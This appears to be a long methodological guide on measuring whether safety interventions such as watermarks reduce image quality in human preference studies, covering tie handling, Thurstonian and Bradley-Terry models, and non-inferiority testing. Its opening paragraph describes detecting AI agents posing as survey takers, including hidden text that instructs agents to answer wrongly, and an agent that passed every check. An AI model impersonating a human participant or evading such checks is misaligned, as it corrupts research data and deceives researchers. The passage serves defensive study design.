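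The most effective test for AI agents that Zhang and colleagues found was recording how participants type, which is impossible if they only click. Adding a short written question, such as "What differed between the last two images?", would provide typing data and help explain no-preference answers. Another effective test used transparent text, which AI agents read but people can't see, to tell agents to give an unlikely answer. Researchers should vary these tests, because an agent built with full knowledge of the survey passed every test it attempted. However, that agent cost $6.23 per survey to run, and the survey paid $1.

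Celebi, Exley and colleagues (2026), in *The Collection of High-Quality Online Data*, recommend running a broad first study, then opening the main study only to participants who gave good data in the first. For a preference study, the first study should test attention and honesty, not willingness to answer "no preference".

### Reporting each pool separately

Combining experts and a crowd in one percentage can hide the experts' preference. Suppose 1,000 crowd answers split evenly between the original and the watermarked image, while 70 of 100 expert answers favour the original. The combined share for the original is 51.8 percent, which isn't significant (p is about 0.23), although the expert result alone would be very unlikely by chance. Giving the experts extra weight doesn't solve the problem. *Agreement of Image Quality Metrics with Radiological Evaluation* (2024) averaged the scores of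 raters with different levels of experience and counted the radiologists' scores double. A different weighting would have changed the average, but no single average would show where the groups disagreed.

If experts see a difference that the crowd doesn't, the developer can't claim that the change is invisible. The crowd's result is still evidence that most users won't notice the change under similar viewing conditions, provided the crowd could see known flaws of about the same size in the graded series. If it couldn't, or if nobody checked, only the experts' result is useful.

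The experts should then say where they looked and whether the flaw would matter in their work. Researchers can also point out the flaw to new crowd participants and ask whether it bothers them. If it doesn't, the flaw is probably acceptable in a casual phone app. For a tool sold to illustrators or photo retouchers, the experts are the users, so their answer should count for more than the crowd's. A flaw that only experts can see today may also become widely known once one of them posts a marked example online.

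## Counting the three answers

A three-way choice produces three counts, which researchers often reduce to a single percentage. Suppose a developer collects 1,000 answers about pairs of images. Participants prefer the image with the intervention in 170 answers, prefer the one without it in 230, and have no preference in the other 600. The intervention's result could be 42.5, 47 or 77 percent, depending on how the developer treats the 600 answers with no preference.

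### Four ways to summarise the same answers

| Method | Calculation | Result for the intervention |
|---|---|---|
| Drop the third answer | 170 / (170 + 230) | 42.5% |
| Split it equally | (170 + 300) / 1,000 | 47% |
| Merge it with wins | (170 + 600) / 1,000 | 77% "equal or better" |
| Net preference | (170 − 230) / 1,000 | −6 points |

All four calculations are correct, but very different sets of answers can produce the same result. In the next table, each row after the first matches the original data on at least one measure. The last column gives the result of a significance test explained below.

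| With / no preference / without | Drop | Split | Merge | Net preference | Sign test (z) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 170 / 600 / 230 | 42.5% | 47% | 77% | −6 | −3.0 |
| 17 / 960 / 23 | 42.5% | 49.7% | 97.7% | −0.6 | −0.9 |
| 470 / 0 / 530 | 47% | 47% | 47% | −6 | −1.9 |
| 0 / 770 / 230 | 0% | 38.5% | 77% | −23 | −15.2 |

Dropping the "no preference" answers hides how many people had a preference. The figure could still be 42.5 percent if 960 of the 1,000 answers were "no preference". It is still useful if the report describes it as a share of decisive answers and says how many there were.

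Merging is the most misleading of the four methods. In the last row, nobody preferred the image with the intervention, yet 77 percent of answers count as "equal or better". The same calculation for the unmodified model in the original data gives 83 percent, so a developer could truthfully advertise either version this way. The neutral value is 50 percent plus half the no-preference rate, which is 80 percent in the original data, so 77 percent there is a slightly bad result. The paper on Safe Latent Diffusion, a form of safety guidance, used a "better or equal" figure of this kind.

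Splitting the no-preference answers is conventional in product testing, and the study of the safety intervention ShieldCLIP did the same. The 2012 edition of ASTM's *Standard Test Method for Paired Preference Test*, which is no longer current, describes splitting as typical but tells researchers to always report the percentage of no-preference answers. Without that percentage, readers can't tell whether a result of 47 percent came from a study in which 600 people had no preference or one in which everyone had a preference.

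Net preference contains the same information as the split share, which is always 50 percent plus half the net preference. Net preference is easier to interpret because zero means both options were chosen equally often and the unit is a share of all answers. Its 95 percent interval here runs from about −9.9 to −2.1 points. Neither figure shows the no-preference rate, and readers cannot recover the three counts from a split share of 47 percent. A report should therefore always give all three counts, which readers can use to calculate every other figure.

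### Testing for a preference

The sign test checks whether decisive answers favour one side more than chance would explain. It ignores the third answer and compares the number of wins, w, with the number of losses, l:

z = (w − l) / √(w + l) = (170 − 230) / √400 = −3

The p-value is about 0.003. Like the other tests in this section, this one assumes independent answers.

The 600 discarded no-preference answers contain almost no information about which side people favour. *TextSeal* also reports a trinomial test, which includes ties. With more than a handful of ties, its p-value was practically the same as the ordinary test's on decisive answers. The no-preference answers do affect the size of the preference, but they don't change z. With 230 losses and 170 wins, z is −3 whether 600 or 60,000 people had no preference.

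A common shortcut is to count each no-preference answer as half a win and then test the total as if it were 470 wins in 1,000 forced choices. This gives a z of −1.9 and a p-value of about 0.06, which isn't significant. The p-value is too high because the test treats each no-preference answer as a coin toss that could have added a whole win or none, when it always adds exactly half. The mistake favours a developer who hopes to find no difference. *The existence of maximum likelihood estimates in the Bradley-Terry model* notes that counting ties as half a win generally violates the binomial assumption, though it can work well for estimating how strong each competitor is.

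### A model of the undecided participant

Unlike these summaries, the 2-AC (two-alternative choice) model separates how much people prefer one image from how readily they answer "no preference". It builds on work from 1927 by the psychologist Louis Thurstone, who treated a judgement as a comparison of two noisy impressions. In the model, a participant forms an impression of how good each image is. The impression varies from one viewing to the next, following a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1. If the two impressions differ by less than a threshold, τ, the participant answers "no preference". Otherwise the participant picks the image that made the better impression.

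The average difference between the two impressions is δ, here positive when people favour the image without the intervention. Subtracting one noisy impression from another gives a difference with a standard deviation of √2, so the probabilities of the three answers are:

P(with) = Φ((−τ − δ)/√2)

P(no preference) = Φ((τ − δ)/√2) − Φ((−τ − δ)/√2)

P(without) = 1 − Φ((τ − δ)/√2)

As before, Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Christensen, Lee and Brockhoff's *R-companion* to their paper on the model shows how to estimate both parameters by hand:

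1. Add up the shares in order. Here 0.17 of answers favour the image with the intervention, and 0.77 either favour it or express no preference.
2. Find the points on the normal curve below which those shares fall, which are −0.954 and 0.739.
3. Multiply both by √2, giving −1.349 and 1.045.
4. Take half the distance between them as τ, which is 1.20, and the midpoint with its sign reversed as δ, which is 0.15.

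Most developers would use software instead. Christensen and Brockhoff (2023) document sensR, a free package for the statistics program R, in *Thurstonian Models for Sensory Discrimination*. The command `twoAC(c(170, 600, 230))` fits the model, where the middle number is the no-preference count. The estimate of δ, which the package calls d-prime, is positive when the last count is larger than the first.

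Published values aren't always on the same scale. The package's source code, *R/twoAC.R*, uses the standard deviation of √2 given above. *Models for Paired Comparison Data* (Cattelan, 2012) sets the standard deviation of the difference to 1, which would make the same estimates 0.11 and 0.85. Comparing two studies therefore requires checking which convention each one used.

A δ of 0.15 is small, but its 95 percent interval runs from about 0.05 to 0.25, so the preference is probably real. *Thurstonian Scaling for Sensory Discrimination Methods* (2025) describes values between 0.5 and 1.0 as a small perceptual difference. That scale is for tests of whether people can tell foods apart, so it is only a rough guide to preferences.

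The model is most useful for comparing studies with different no-preference rates. Suppose another group has the same δ of 0.15 but is more cautious, with a τ of 1.8. Out of 1,000 answers, about 84 would favour the image with the intervention, 794 would express no preference, and 122 would favour the image without it. Net preference would shrink from −6 to −3.8 points even though people's impressions of the images hadn't changed. A developer could therefore make an intervention look less harmful by encouraging participants to be cautious, for example with a strict definition of when to state a preference.

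Bojesen Christensen, Lee and Brockhoff (2012), in *Estimation of the Thurstonian model for the 2-AC protocol*, show that the model is closely related to a cumulative probit model, a standard form of regression for ordered answers. Researchers can therefore test whether δ differs between groups, such as experts and a crowd. The *R-companion* runs this test on invented data in which 100 women answer 20/20/60 and 100 men answer 10/20/70. Although the counts look fairly different, the difference isn't quite significant (p is about 0.07).

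The basic model assumes that everyone has the same δ and τ, so its estimates can be misread when people's tastes are opposed. In the earlier example of opposed groups, the answers were 140/120/140 for placebo pairs and 160/80/160 for real pairs. The model estimates δ as zero both times, while τ falls from 0.54 to 0.36, as if people were less cautious with the real pairs. If the same people judged both kinds of pairs, differing tastes are a more plausible explanation. When each person judges several pairs, researchers can use an extension by Bojesen Christensen and colleagues that estimates how much δ varies between people. The *R-companion* applies it to a preference test of two yoghurts.

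### Comparing several systems

To compare several candidate interventions and the unmodified model at once, developers usually use the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each system i a positive strength, π_i. In a forced choice between systems i and j, a participant picks i with probability π_i / (π_i + π_j). A system with twice the strength of another therefore wins, on average, two-thirds of the comparisons between them.

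This model does not allow for ties. According to *A Statistical Framework for Ranking LLM-Based Chatbots* (2024), earlier work on Chatbot Arena counted each tie as half a win and half a loss. Two extensions from the statistics literature treat a tie as a separate outcome.

Rao and Kupper's extension, from 1967, adds a threshold, θ, which is 1 when ties never happen and larger when they are common:

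P(i preferred) = π_i / (π_i + θπ_j)

P(j preferred) = π_j / (π_j + θπ_i)

The remaining probability is the probability of a tie. Cattelan shows that this model is a threshold model like the 2-AC, but with a logistic curve instead of a normal one.

Davidson's extension, from 1970, adds a parameter, ν, for how common ties are:

P(i preferred) = π_i / (π_i + π_j + ν√(π_iπ_j))

P(no preference) = ν√(π_iπ_j) / (π_i + π_j + ν√(π_iπ_j))

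Davidson wanted the ratio of wins to losses to depend only on the two strengths, as Luce's choice axiom requires. *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties* (2024) notes that Rao and Kupper's model doesn't satisfy this axiom. *Interpretable Feature Discovery from Unstructured Data Using LLMs and Statistical Choice Models* (2026) describes Davidson's model as "gated", meaning that one part determines whether the answer is decisive and another determines which side wins. In Rao and Kupper's model, the threshold affects both.

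The difference is easiest to see if we imagine that the 600 people with no preference in the original example had to choose.

| Method | Share of the 600 choosing the intervention | Share of all 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Davidson (the same as dropping) | 42.5% | 42.5% |
| Rao–Kupper | 47.2% | 45.3% |
| 2-AC | 47.9% | 45.7% |
| Equal split | 50% | 47% |

Davidson's model implies that undecided people lean as strongly towards the unmodified model as everyone else does. The two threshold models imply a weaker lean, and splitting implies none. The threshold models seem the most plausible for images, since people who were unsure in the dot-counting study apparently knew a little more than they thought. But data from a single pair of systems can't show which model is right, because each of the three has two adjustable parameters and fits the three counts exactly. Only a forced-choice study of the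 same images would show how the 600 undecided people would answer.

The choice often makes little difference to how systems rank. *Ranking in the generalized Bradley-Terry models when the strong connection condition fails* (2014) explains that if every pair of systems is compared the same number of times, Davidson's model gives the same ranking as a points table with two points for a win, one for a tie and none for a loss. Splitting ties also gives this ranking.

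Cattelan compares splitting with a three-answer model on real data. In Vienna, 303 students compared six universities for a semester abroad, and about 11 percent of their answers expressed no preference. Both methods ranked the universities in the same order and estimated nearly the same strengths. After splitting, the estimated probability that a student preferred London to Paris was 66 percent. The three-answer model is more informative because it estimates no preference separately, giving 61 percent for London, 28 percent for Paris and 11 percent for no preference. Cattelan warns that the results can differ more when many people have no preference, as they often do in watermark studies.

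A more elaborate model may not fit better. *A Bayesian Bradley-Terry model to compare multiple ML algorithms* (2022) tested Davidson's model on comparisons of machine-learning algorithms and found that it fitted worse than dropping ties, splitting them, or counting each as a win for both sides. The comparison may have been unfair, because Davidson's model had to predict the ties and the simpler methods didn't. Still, the result is a reason to check a model's predicted counts against the real ones.

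One likely cause of a poor fit is the assumption that a single tie parameter, ν, suits every pair. *Davidson-Luce model for multi-item choice with ties* (2019) notes that different values suit different applications, and the same can be true of different pairs within one image study. For example, a watermarked image and its original may tie 95 percent of the time, while two unrelated generators of equal quality tie 20 percent of the time. Davidson's model can't match both figures because it predicts the same tie rate for any two equally strong systems. The developer should estimate a separate ν for each kind of pair or analyse the watermark comparison on its own.

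### How a majority vote creates ties

The counts so far are of individual answers. Some researchers instead have several people judge each pair and report only the majority verdict, which can greatly increase the number of ties.

Suppose three people judge each pair independently, and each has a 30 percent chance of preferring the image with the intervention, a 40 percent chance of having no preference, and a 30 percent chance of preferring the image without it. At least two of the three have no preference for 35.2 percent of the pairs:

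3 × 0.4² × 0.6 + 0.4³ = 0.352

For another 21.6 percent, each person gives a different answer:

6 × 0.3 × 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.216

If the researchers record these split votes as ties, the tie rate is 56.8 percent, although only 40 percent of individual answers were "no preference." In more than a third of those ties, one person preferred the image with the intervention and another preferred the one without it.

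Majority voting can also change the apparent size of a preference. If individual answers follow the 17/60/23 percent pattern of the main example, majority voting raises the tie rate from 60 to about 79 percent. Net preference barely moves, but the intervention's share of decisive results drops from 42.5 to about 36 percent. Net preference shrinks too when preferences are rarer. With individual answers of 5/87/8 percent, it goes from −3 points to about −1.1, because people who dislike the intervention are seldom in the majority for any pair. These examples assume that votes on the same pair are independent. Real votes aren't fully independent, since some differences are easier to see than others, so the distortion is usually smaller.

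*TextSeal*, the May 2026 paper on Meta's watermark for AI-written text, shows how this works in a large study. The researchers generated answers to 6,000 questions in five languages, with and without the watermark. Three annotators judged each pair. All had postgraduate education, native-level fluency and at least two years of experience. After majority voting, the results were:

| Result | Pairs |
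|---|---|
| Watermarked answer preferred | 643 |
| Unwatermarked answer preferred | 620 |
| Both equally good | 2,874 |
| Both equally bad | 1,157 |
| No majority | 706 |

The paper combines the last three rows into 4,737 ties, or 79 percent of pairs. If split votes weren't counted as ties, the rate would be 67 percent. In Japanese, split votes made up 224 of the 727 ties. The table doesn't show how many of the 706 split votes contain two opposite preferences and how many are, for example, one vote for "both good", one for "both bad" and one for a single image.

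At least two of the three annotators gave the same answer for 88 percent of pairs, which the paper calls high agreement. That is less impressive than it sounds, because if three people chose at random among four answers, at least two would match 62.5 percent of the time. All three annotators agreed on only 39 percent of pairs, and on 17 percent in Japanese.

The split votes don't explain the study's main result. The watermarked answers won 50.9 percent of the decisive verdicts (p = 0.54), and the net preference of +0.4 points barely changes if the 706 split pairs are left out. This is good evidence that neither version was much more popular overall, but weaker evidence about whether the watermark was noticeable. The paper treats ties as direct evidence that annotators "could not distinguish between outputs", although they were comparing two differently worded texts and may have liked them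 equally. The 1,157 pairs in which both answers were bad add little evidence either way.

An image study with several judgements per pair should count the individual answers. For example, 6,000 pairs with three judges each would give 18,000 answers, divided among the three possible responses. The analysis then has to account for each pair having three answers. If a study needs one verdict per pair, for instance to find the images that an intervention spoils, it should list split votes as a separate category.

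## Testing a claim that quality has not fallen

A developer who adds a safety intervention usually hopes to report that quality hasn't fallen. Suppose a study collects 100 answers. Participants prefer the image with the intervention in 18 of them, prefer the one without it in 20, and have no preference in 62. Net preference is −2 points, and the sign test gives a p-value of about 0.87. This result doesn't show that quality was unaffected, because the 95 percent interval for net preference runs from about −14 to +10 points. There could be no loss at all, or a loss large enough to put users off.

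### Why a non-significant result isn't enough

*Beyond “Non-Significant” Results* (Tomek, Caldwell and Eisner, 2026) explains that a result may be non-significant either because any difference is too small to matter or because the study was too small or too noisy to detect a difference that matters. A developer who wanted a non-significant result could therefore get one by asking fewer people.

*Foveated Diffusion* (2026) speeds up image generation by producing full detail only where the viewer is looking. Eleven participants saw pairs of images, each for one second, and said which had the higher visual quality. The faster method's images won 47.3 percent of 220 comparisons with ordinary full-resolution images (p = 0.48), and the paper concludes that the two are "perceptually indistinguishable". Even if all 220 answers were independent, the 95 percent interval would run from about 41 to 54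 percent. Participants strongly preferred both methods to a cruder one, so they could evidently see large flaws, but this is weak evidence that they could see small ones.

*TextSeal*, the paper on Meta's text watermark, also compares how often the model refused to answer with and without the watermark. Out of 6,000 questions, the model refused 21 only when the watermark was on and 15 only when it was off (p = 0.41). Here the 95 percent interval for the difference runs from about −0.1 to +0.3 percentage points, so a large increase in refusals is very unlikely. Judged by their p-values alone, the two studies would seem to provide about equally good evidence.

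Researchers in other fields make the same mistake. *Reporting and interpreting non-significant results in animal cognition research* examined 278 claims about non-significant results in paper abstracts. Researchers claimed that there was no effect in 63 percent of them, and correctly said that there was no significant difference in only 26 percent.

*Making 'null effects' informative* explains that no test can show that a difference is exactly zero. *Nonsignificance misinterpreted as an effect’s absence in psychology* argues that some true effect nearly always exists, so researchers mainly need to find its direction and size. A developer can still show that any loss in quality is smaller than a stated amount.

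### Non-inferiority and equivalence tests

The margin is the largest loss of quality that the developer would accept as unimportant. The developer has to set it before anyone sees the data. A non-inferiority test starts from the assumption that the true loss is at least as large as the margin and checks whether the data contradict this. It does not measure how large any gain might be.

To run the test on net preference, score each answer as +1 if it favours the image with the intervention, −1 if it favours the one without, and 0 for no preference. The average score is the net preference, d = p₁ − p₂, where p₁ and p₂ are the shares preferring the image with and without the intervention. The squared scores average p₁ + p₂, so the standard error, which measures how much d would vary between repetitions of the study, is

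SE = √((p₁ + p₂ − (p₁ − p₂)²)/n)

With 100 answers split 18/62/20, the standard error is about 6.2 points. With 2,500 independent answers split the same way, it is about 1.23 points. If the margin, m, is 5 points, the test statistic for the larger study is

z = (d + m)/SE = (−2 + 5)/1.23 ≈ 2.4

This is above 1.645, the cut-off for a one-sided test at the 5 percent level, so the study shows non-inferiority. The 90 percent interval leads to the same decision, because it leaves 5 percent outside each end. Its lower bound is about −4 points, which is inside the margin.

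An equivalence test also checks that any gain is smaller than the margin. The usual method is the two one-sided tests procedure (TOST), which Donald Schuirmann analysed in 1987 for comparing versions of a drug. Both tests must succeed, which happens when the whole 90 percent confidence interval lies between −m and +m. *Equivalence Tests* (Lakens, 2017) introduced TOST to psychologists and recommends setting the margin at the smallest effect that would matter.

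| Independent answers, split 18/62/20 | 90% interval for net preference | Significant preference? | Within a 5-point margin? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | −12.1 to +8.1 | No | Not shown |
| 2,500 | −4.0 to 0.0 | No | Yes |
| 10,000 | −3.0 to −1.0 | Yes | Yes |

In the last row, the intervention made the images slightly less popular, but by less than the margin. This result doesn't support the claim that quality is unchanged. The developer should report the small loss and its size, and explain why it is acceptable.

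A claim that quality has not fallen needs only a non-inferiority test. In *TextSeal*, the watermark passed an equivalence test overall with a margin of 5 points. The net preference was +0.4 points, with a 90 percent interval from −0.6 to +1.4. The watermark narrowly failed in Arabic because the interval there reached +5.2 points, so annotators may have preferred the watermarked answers by more than the margin. The lower end of the Arabic interval was about −1.2 points, so the watermark would easily have passed a non-inferiority test.

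Neither test can establish that a change is invisible. That claim still needs a forced choice, with its own margin above 50 percent correct.

*Saying 'no' with confidence* (Halsey, 2025) also describes Bayesian methods. A credible interval, the Bayesian counterpart of a confidence interval, can be compared with a margin in the same way. A Bayes factor instead compares how well the data fit no effect with how well they fit a specified range of effects. Choosing that range still requires judgement.

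### Who should set the margin

ASTM leaves the corresponding decision in product tests to the research team, and says that everyone affected by the result should agree on acceptable error rates beforehand. For a safety intervention, it would be better if they also agreed on the margin, because a developer who sets it alone has a reason to make it wide. Users can say what loss of quality they would notice or mind, and the safety team can explain what the intervention achieves.

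A margin is best based on evidence about what people care about. *Making 'null effects' informative* reports that back pain research treats 9 millimetres on a 100-millimetre scale as the smallest important difference, because that is where patients start to say they feel "slightly better" instead of "equal". An image developer could similarly show people flaws of varying severity and ask at what point they would start to mind. The developer could also measure the net preference against a change that users already accept, such as the JPEG compression the service applies before delivering images. *SCOOTER* (2025), a framework for testing whether people notice images altered to fool software, also bases its limits on data.

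A rule of thumb is a weaker basis for choosing the margin. *Direct Preference Density Alignment for Conversational Audio Equalization* (2026) compared two sound-adjustment systems using ratings on a five-point scale. The researchers set a margin of 0.25 points and defended it as stricter than a common rule, half the standard deviation of the ratings, which would have allowed 0.44. The 90 percent interval for the difference ran from +0.002 to +0.229, so the systems passed as equivalent. They would have failed with a margin of 0.2. The rule also has the perverse effect of permitting a larger difference when participants are careless, because their ratings vary more.

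Some fields have a convention. Tomek and colleagues note, for example, that tests of generic drugs require the 90 percent interval for the ratio of drug absorption to lie between 0.80 and 1.25. There seems to be no such convention for generated images, and the *TextSeal* appendix that describes the test gives no reason for choosing 5 points.

A developer can reasonably accept a larger loss of quality from an intervention that prevents serious harm. For example, they might tolerate a 15-point loss from a method that stops a model producing sexual images of real people, but not from an optional label. The benefit is a reason to release the intervention, but it doesn't justify saying that quality hasn't fallen, because a larger benefit doesn't make the loss seem smaller to users.

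A margin in net preference can also mislead when most people have no preference. Suppose 96 percent of answers are "no preference" and the other 4 percent all favour the unmodified model. Net preference is −4 points, so a large enough study would meet a 5-point margin even though nobody preferred the safer model's image. Cautious participants can have a similar effect. In the earlier example, greater caution alone moved net preference from −6 to −3.8 points, which is inside the margin. The developer should therefore consider the expected no-preference rate when choosing the margin, and also report how the decisive answers split.

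Small losses can also add up. If a developer tests each new release only against the previous one, five releases could each lose 3 points and still pass. Comparing every release with the original unmodified model avoids this.

### How many answers a study needs

The number of answers depends mostly on the gap between the expected result and the margin. For a non-inferiority test at the 5 percent level with an 80 percent chance of success, the number of independent answers is approximately

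n = (1.645 + 0.842)² × (p₁ + p₂ − d²)/(m + d)²

Here d is the true net preference, which is negative if people prefer the unmodified model. The table assumes that 38 percent of answers are decisive, as in the worked example.

| Margin | Answers needed if there is no true loss | Answers needed if the true net preference is −2 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 points | 235 | about 370 |
| 5 points | 940 | about 2,600 |
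| 3 points | about 2,600 | about 23,500 |

A developer who expects a small loss in quality should plan a larger study than one who expects none. A study of 940 answers would be large enough to show non-inferiority at a 5-point margin if the true net preference were zero, but it would probably fail to do so if the true net preference were −2 points.

The tables in ASTM's standard follow the same pattern for forced choices. At the error rates the standard suggests for showing that two products are equally liked, a study needs 158 people to rule out a 60–40 split and 618 to rule out a 55–45 split. A 5-point margin in net preference corresponds to an even narrower split, 52.5 to 47.5.

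The standard lets researchers conclude that products are equally liked when a study of the planned size finds no significant preference. This is much safer than drawing that conclusion from a study of arbitrary size, because the planned size is large enough to make a large preference hard to miss. The interval is more informative, though, and the standard uses one when fewer people than planned take part.

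### When answers aren't independent

ASTM's standard doesn't cover tests in which each person answers more than once, but participants in image studies usually judge many pairs. *Uncertainty in Online Experiments with Dependent Data* (2013) describes a response as the result of an overall average, the person's tendency, the item's tendency, and that person's particular reaction to that item. In a watermark study, for example, one participant may dislike slightly softened textures in every picture, and one picture may have a clear sky in which everyone notices the mark.

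Suppose the 2,500 answers in the worked example come from 100 people who each judge 25 different pairs. The correlation between two answers from the same person is 0.05, meaning that stable differences between people account for about a twentieth of the variation. The variance of the net preference then grows by a factor of

1 + (25 − 1) × 0.05 = 2.2

The standard error rises from 1.23 to 1.83 points, and the lower bound of the 90 percent interval falls from −4.03 to −5.01, so the study now narrowly misses the margin even though its percentages are unchanged. Its answers provide about as much information as 1,136 independent answers would.

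A result that misses the margin this narrowly is inconclusive and doesn't show that the intervention is harmful. The developer should report it and plan a larger study. Adding a few answers at a time and stopping as soon as the bound rises above −5 would give the developer many chances to pass by luck.

Recruiting more people would help much more than collecting more answers from each person. If 500 people gave 5 answers each, the variance would be only 1.2 times what it would be if all the answers were independent, and the lower bound would be −4.2. Asking the original 100 people for 100 answers each would quadruple the work but raise the equivalent number of independent answers only from 1,136 to about 1,680.

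The same applies to images. The next table keeps the 100 people with 25 answers each and also assumes a correlation of 0.05 between answers about the same pair.

| Different image pairs | Answers per pair | Variance grows by | Lower 90% bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,500 | 1 | 2.2 times | −5.0 |
| 500 | 5 | 2.4 times | −5.1 |
| 100 | 25 | 3.4 times | −5.7 |
| 25 | 100 | 7.2 times | −7.4 |

With only 25 pairs, even a million participants would leave the lower bound at about −6.5. Adding participants makes the measurements of those pairs more precise but provides little information about other images the model might produce.

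In a real study, nobody knows these correlations in advance. Resampling both people and images estimates their effect from the data. Art Owen's *The pigeonhole bootstrap* (2007) gives a simple method:

1. Draw as many participants as the study had, at random and with replacement, so that some appear more than once and others not at all.
2. Draw the image pairs in the same way.
3. Keep the answers for which both the person and the pair were drawn. If the person was drawn twice and the pair three times, count the answer six times.
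4. Calculate the net preference, and repeat the whole process several thousand times.

The 90 percent interval is the middle 90 percent of the results. If several images share a prompt, the researchers should draw whole prompts instead of single images, since images from one prompt may have the same weakness.

*Regression Analysis of Proportion Outcomes with Random Effects* (2018) notes that no resampling method gives exactly the right variance when both people and items vary. This one tends to make the interval somewhat too wide, which is the safer error for a claim of no loss. A developer can instead fit a mixed-effects model, which directly estimates the variation between people and between images. *SCOOTER* does this before running its equivalence test and provides code for the analysis.

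### An even result that hid two uneven ones

Goyal, Ruiz and Meisami (2026) used this kind of resampling in *ATune*, a study of a small model that retouches photographs by setting the sliders of ordinary editing software. The model isn't a safety intervention, but the researchers also had to show that two sets of pictures were about equally good. They recruited 157 people, who gave 9,253 answers about 1,837 pairs of edited photographs. The question was "Which image is better?", and participants could answer "About the same". They did so 9.8 percent of the time, and the main analysis excludes those answers.

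In one comparison, ATune's edits won 50.5 percent of the decisive answers against those of Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, which set the sliders of the same software. The 95 percent interval, from 46.8 to 54.2, is about twice as wide as one calculated from the published counts as if the answers were independent. The method tends to overestimate, which accounts for some of the extra width. After the rough correction Owen suggests, the variance would still be about 2.3 times that of independent answers, close to the 2.2 in the worked example.

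Goyal and colleagues treat the two as equally preferred because the interval is close to 50 percent. As net preference over all answers, the 95 percent interval runs from roughly −6 to +7 points. The researchers cite Lakens's paper on equivalence tests but state no margin, so a reader can't tell whether that range is close enough to zero or what result would have counted as unequal.

The three photo collections are a bigger problem for the claim.

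| Collection | ATune's share of decisive answers (95% interval) | Net preference over all answers |
|---|---|---|
| FiveK, a standard retouching collection | 44.2% (38.4–49.8) | −11 points |
| PPR10K, portraits | 56.1% (49.3–62.8) | +11 points |
| SPAQ, smartphone photographs | 51.2% (45.3–57.1) | +2 points |
| All three, weighted equally | 50.5% (46.8–54.2) | +1 point |

Participants leaned towards Claude's edits on FiveK and towards ATune's on PPR10K. ATune's share was 11.9 points higher on PPR10K than on FiveK, with a 95 percent interval from 3.3 to 20.6. These two collections differ the most of the three, so chance has probably exaggerated the gap somewhat, but it is unlikely to explain all of it. The even overall result therefore depends on giving each collection the same weight. For someone who edited four pictures like those in FiveK for every portrait like those in PPR10K, ATune's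 expected share would be about 47 percent.

Goyal and colleagues published the separate results, which many papers omit. They also report that the platform had no attention checks, and careless answers would make the two sets of edits look more evenly matched.

In *Anchoring and Steering Diffusion*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2026) wanted to show that their method AnchorSteer, which makes generated images match complicated prompts better, didn't reduce visual quality. When participants compared its images with those from the unmodified model, AnchorSteer won 43.5 percent of the comparisons on quality, tied 31.2 percent and lost 25.3 percent. They call this "comparable performance" and interpret the win rate and the many ties as a sign that quality had not fallen.

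Ties are weak evidence that quality has not fallen, because they can mean too many things. The net preference of +18 points, which the paper doesn't calculate, is better evidence. About 33 independent answers with that split would be enough to show non-inferiority with a 5-point margin. The claim is therefore probably right for the average image. But nobody can check it, because Wang and colleagues don't report the number of participants or answers, an interval or a margin.

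Participants also judged which image matched the prompt better, and AnchorSteer won 65.3 percent of those comparisons. ASTM advises against asking further questions about the same samples because the first answer may bias the later ones. If the same people judged prompt match and image quality together, some may have favoured the better match when judging quality too. Using a separate group of participants for each question would avoid this.

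### What averages miss

Even a precise average can't rule out rare or concentrated damage. In a preference study, a ruined face and a slightly duller sky each count as one answer. If an intervention ruins 1 image in 100 and leaves the rest unchanged, net preference falls by at most 1 point, which would easily pass a 5-point margin. *Foveated Diffusion*, for example, shows occasional colour mismatches and visible breaks at the border of the detailed region, and the 47.3 percent result doesn't measure how often they occur.

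To test for rare flaws, a study needs to measure the artefact rate and set a separate limit for it. Suppose participants inspect 1,000 images made with the intervention and find no flaws. If the true rate were r, the chance of this result would be (1 − r)¹⁰⁰⁰, which is 5 percent when r is about 0.3 percent. The study therefore can't rule out rates below 0.3 percent. Dividing 3 by the number of images gives approximately this rate. For a system that has marked ten billion images, 0.3 percent would be 30 million flawed images.

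The calculation assumes that participants notice every flawed image. If they notice only half, the upper limit on the flaw rate doubles to about 0.6 percent. Showing the same 1,000 images to more people would help catch missed flaws, but it wouldn't show how often other images are flawed. Ruling out a rate above 0.01 percent would take about 30,000 images with no flaws.

Few developers can afford to have people inspect that many. They can search for failures instead, for example by having software score a very large set and having people inspect the worst-scoring images. Goyal and colleagues used a simple version of this to choose their examples. They ranked the photographs by how strongly computed scores favoured ATune's edit, then showed one from near the top, one from the middle and one from near the bottom. This makes it harder to hand-pick examples, but software will miss some failures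 that people would find. The best of the nine scores agreed with the majority of human raters on only 64 percent of pairs.

An intervention may also damage only one kind of image. In the earlier example of a watermark that spoiled line drawings, net preference was −80 points for the drawings but −4 points across all images, so the watermark would pass a test with a 5-point margin if the study were large enough.

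The remedy is to name in advance the kinds of image most likely to lose quality and require each one to pass. This doesn't increase the risk of a false claim, because a single failure blocks the claim, but it requires many more answers. If there are five kinds of image, none has truly lost quality, and 38 percent of answers express a preference, an 80 percent chance that all five pass requires about 1,700 independent answers for each kind, or 8,500 in total. A developer who can't collect that many should narrow the claim, for example to photographs.

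### A pre-registration checklist

Pre-registration means publishing a dated plan before collecting the data. It lets readers check that the developer didn't choose the margin, the exclusions or the groups of images after seeing which choices would produce a pass. A plan for a claim of no lost quality should state:

1. The exact claim, including the kind of quality, the users, the kinds of image and the viewing conditions it covers.
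2. The wording of the question and every answer option, and whether participants can skip a pair.
3. The main measure, such as net preference over all answers, and how the analysis will treat the no-preference answers.
4. The margin, the reason for it, and who agreed to it.
5. Whether the test is for non-inferiority or equivalence, and at what error rate.
6. The number of people, image pairs and answers per person, with the assumed no-preference rate and correlations behind those numbers.
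7. When data collection will stop, and whether anyone will look at the results before then.
8. How the researchers will choose prompts and seeds, and how they will count refusals and failed images.
9. The rules for excluding participants, and the placebo and graded pairs that will show whether the remaining ones can see known flaws.
10. The result on those graded pairs that would make the study uninformative, whatever the net preference.
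11. The kinds of image and groups of participants that must each pass separately.
12. The highest acceptable artefact rate, and the number of images that people will inspect to test it.
13. The method for handling repeated answers from the same people and about the same images, preferably with the code.
14. What the developer will publish if the study misses the margin.

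## Judging studies of watermarks

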